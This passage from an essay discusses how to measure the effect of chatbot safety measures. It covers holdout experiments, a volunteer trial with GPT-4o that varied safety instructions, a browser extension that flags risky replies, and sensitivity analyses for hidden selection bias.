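Safety experiments would also be harder to learn from. Each advertising result was based on thousands of recorded events, while a safety test might record only a few hundred harms, so its estimate of the effect would be imprecise. Safety measures also differ more from one another than ads do. Experience with content filters may therefore be a poor guide to crisis prompts, if experience with large advertisers didn't carry over well even to small ones.

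A single calibration factor is more realistic. In Twitter's test of its prompt, the number of averted replies measured with the holdout was about 0.67 times the number that would have been estimated from the log. Twitter could reasonably apply this factor to a slightly reworded version of the same prompt, but using it for a suicide helpline message would be a guess.

Companies could build a larger collection of experiments without withholding any safety measures, by recording harm in the randomised tests they already run on many ordinary changes, such as new layouts and models. If they also surveyed some users, they could learn whether people usually feel better when the logged harm rate falls. This would help only if some of the changes affected harm enough to measure, since hundreds of effects close to zero are of little use for fitting a model.

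### What recruited volunteers can show

Researchers can also recruit volunteers and randomise the measure among them. This gives a proper experiment with informed consent. The main assumption is then that volunteers respond as ordinary users would.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with 2,302 British adults. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot had detailed safety instructions, gave specific advice, and had personal information about the participant. A control group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to report on their well-being.

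The safety instructions had no detectable effect on how often the chatbot produced harmful advice, but the trial was too small to support the researchers' conclusion that such prompting has limited impact. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and 22 participants would have received one. Reliably detecting even a halving of that number would take about 6,500 people in each group, but the trial had about 1,000 with each version of the instructions. The researchers did not do a formal power analysis beforehand.

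The trial was much better at measuring well-being than harmful advice, because every participant had a well-being score and hardly any received harmful advice. It detected a gain of 0.05 on the researchers' well-being scale when the chatbot had personal information. The safety instructions had no detectable effect on well-being, so an effect much larger than 0.05 is unlikely for similar people after one conversation.

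The trial could not show whether safety instructions protect people from the consequences of bad advice, because a separate filter replaced harmful messages before anyone read them, whichever instructions the chatbot had. Using the filter was ethically right, and it let the researchers count the harmful messages the chatbot would have sent. Luettgau and colleagues also caution against applying their results to vulnerable people or to long periods of use, which are the cases that cause most concern.

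A smaller study shows how much the estimated effect depends on the comparison group. For *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that checks each chatbot reply and flags problems such as overconfidence or flattery. Forty-five frequent chatbot users ran the extension for two weeks, with its flags hidden in the first week and visible in the second.

Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the tool had made them more aware of potential harms, but their behaviour changed less. They questioned, checked or corrected the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged replies in the first week and 10.8% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant across participants. They also reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often in the second week, perhaps because they were relying on the tool to catch mistakes.

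Everyone saw the flags in the same week, so a change in what people used the chatbot for could have produced any of these differences. Participants could also earn up to $40 for rating the flags, which gave them a reason to pay attention that ordinary users wouldn't have. The study could show that people found the tool clear and tolerable, and it might have detected a very large change in behaviour, but it had little chance of detecting a modest one.

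The extension already recorded hidden flags, so it could easily have randomised whether to show each flag. Detecting a rise from 8.7% to 10.8% would take at least 2,800 replies with a visible flag and 2,800 with a hidden one, and more if seeing one flag changes how people treat the next. Because the extension works without the chatbot company's help, outside researchers could run such a study.

### Looking for hidden selection

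When a company has only an adjusted comparison, it can test for selection with a negative-control outcome, which the measure can't affect but hidden differences between users probably would affect.

For example, Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, found that before the flu season started, people over 65 who had been vaccinated against flu were 61% less likely to die than those who hadn't. The vaccine can't have prevented deaths from flu when hardly any flu was circulating, so healthier people must have been more likely to get vaccinated.

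A chatbot company could check in the same way whether families with a parental control also have fewer hacked accounts. If the control seems to prevent 40% of hackings, the difference is probably due to those families being more careful. The company could use the 40% to correct its estimate for other harms, but only by assuming that carefulness affects those harms and hackings equally. Finding no difference in hackings would be only mildly reassuring, because some other hidden trait could affect self-harm without affecting account security.

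The company can also calculate how strong hidden selection would have to be to explain its whole result. Suppose a hidden trait is A times as common in one group as in the other and multiplies the risk of harm by B. The most it can distort the ratio of the two groups' harm rates is a factor of

```
A × B / (A + B − 1)
```

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turn this into a single number by setting A and B equal. If one group's harm rate is R times the other's, the trait must reach at least

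```
E = R + √( R × (R − 1) )
```

Smokers in early studies died of lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. That makes E about 17, and nobody could name a plausible trait that was 17 times as common among smokers and also raised the risk 17-fold.

Smaller ratios are much less secure. In the Illinois wellness trial, non-participants were 2.1 times as likely as participants to leave their jobs, so E is 3.7. The experiment suggested that most of this gap was due to selection, even though a trait that strong might have seemed unlikely. An existing plan to leave could be such a trait, since it multiplies the chance of leaving by far more than 3.7.

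If users of a safety measure come to harm 20% less often than similar non-users, R is 1.25 and E is only 1.8. A recent bereavement or an attentive parent could easily make that much difference, and a chatbot company would often have no record of either.
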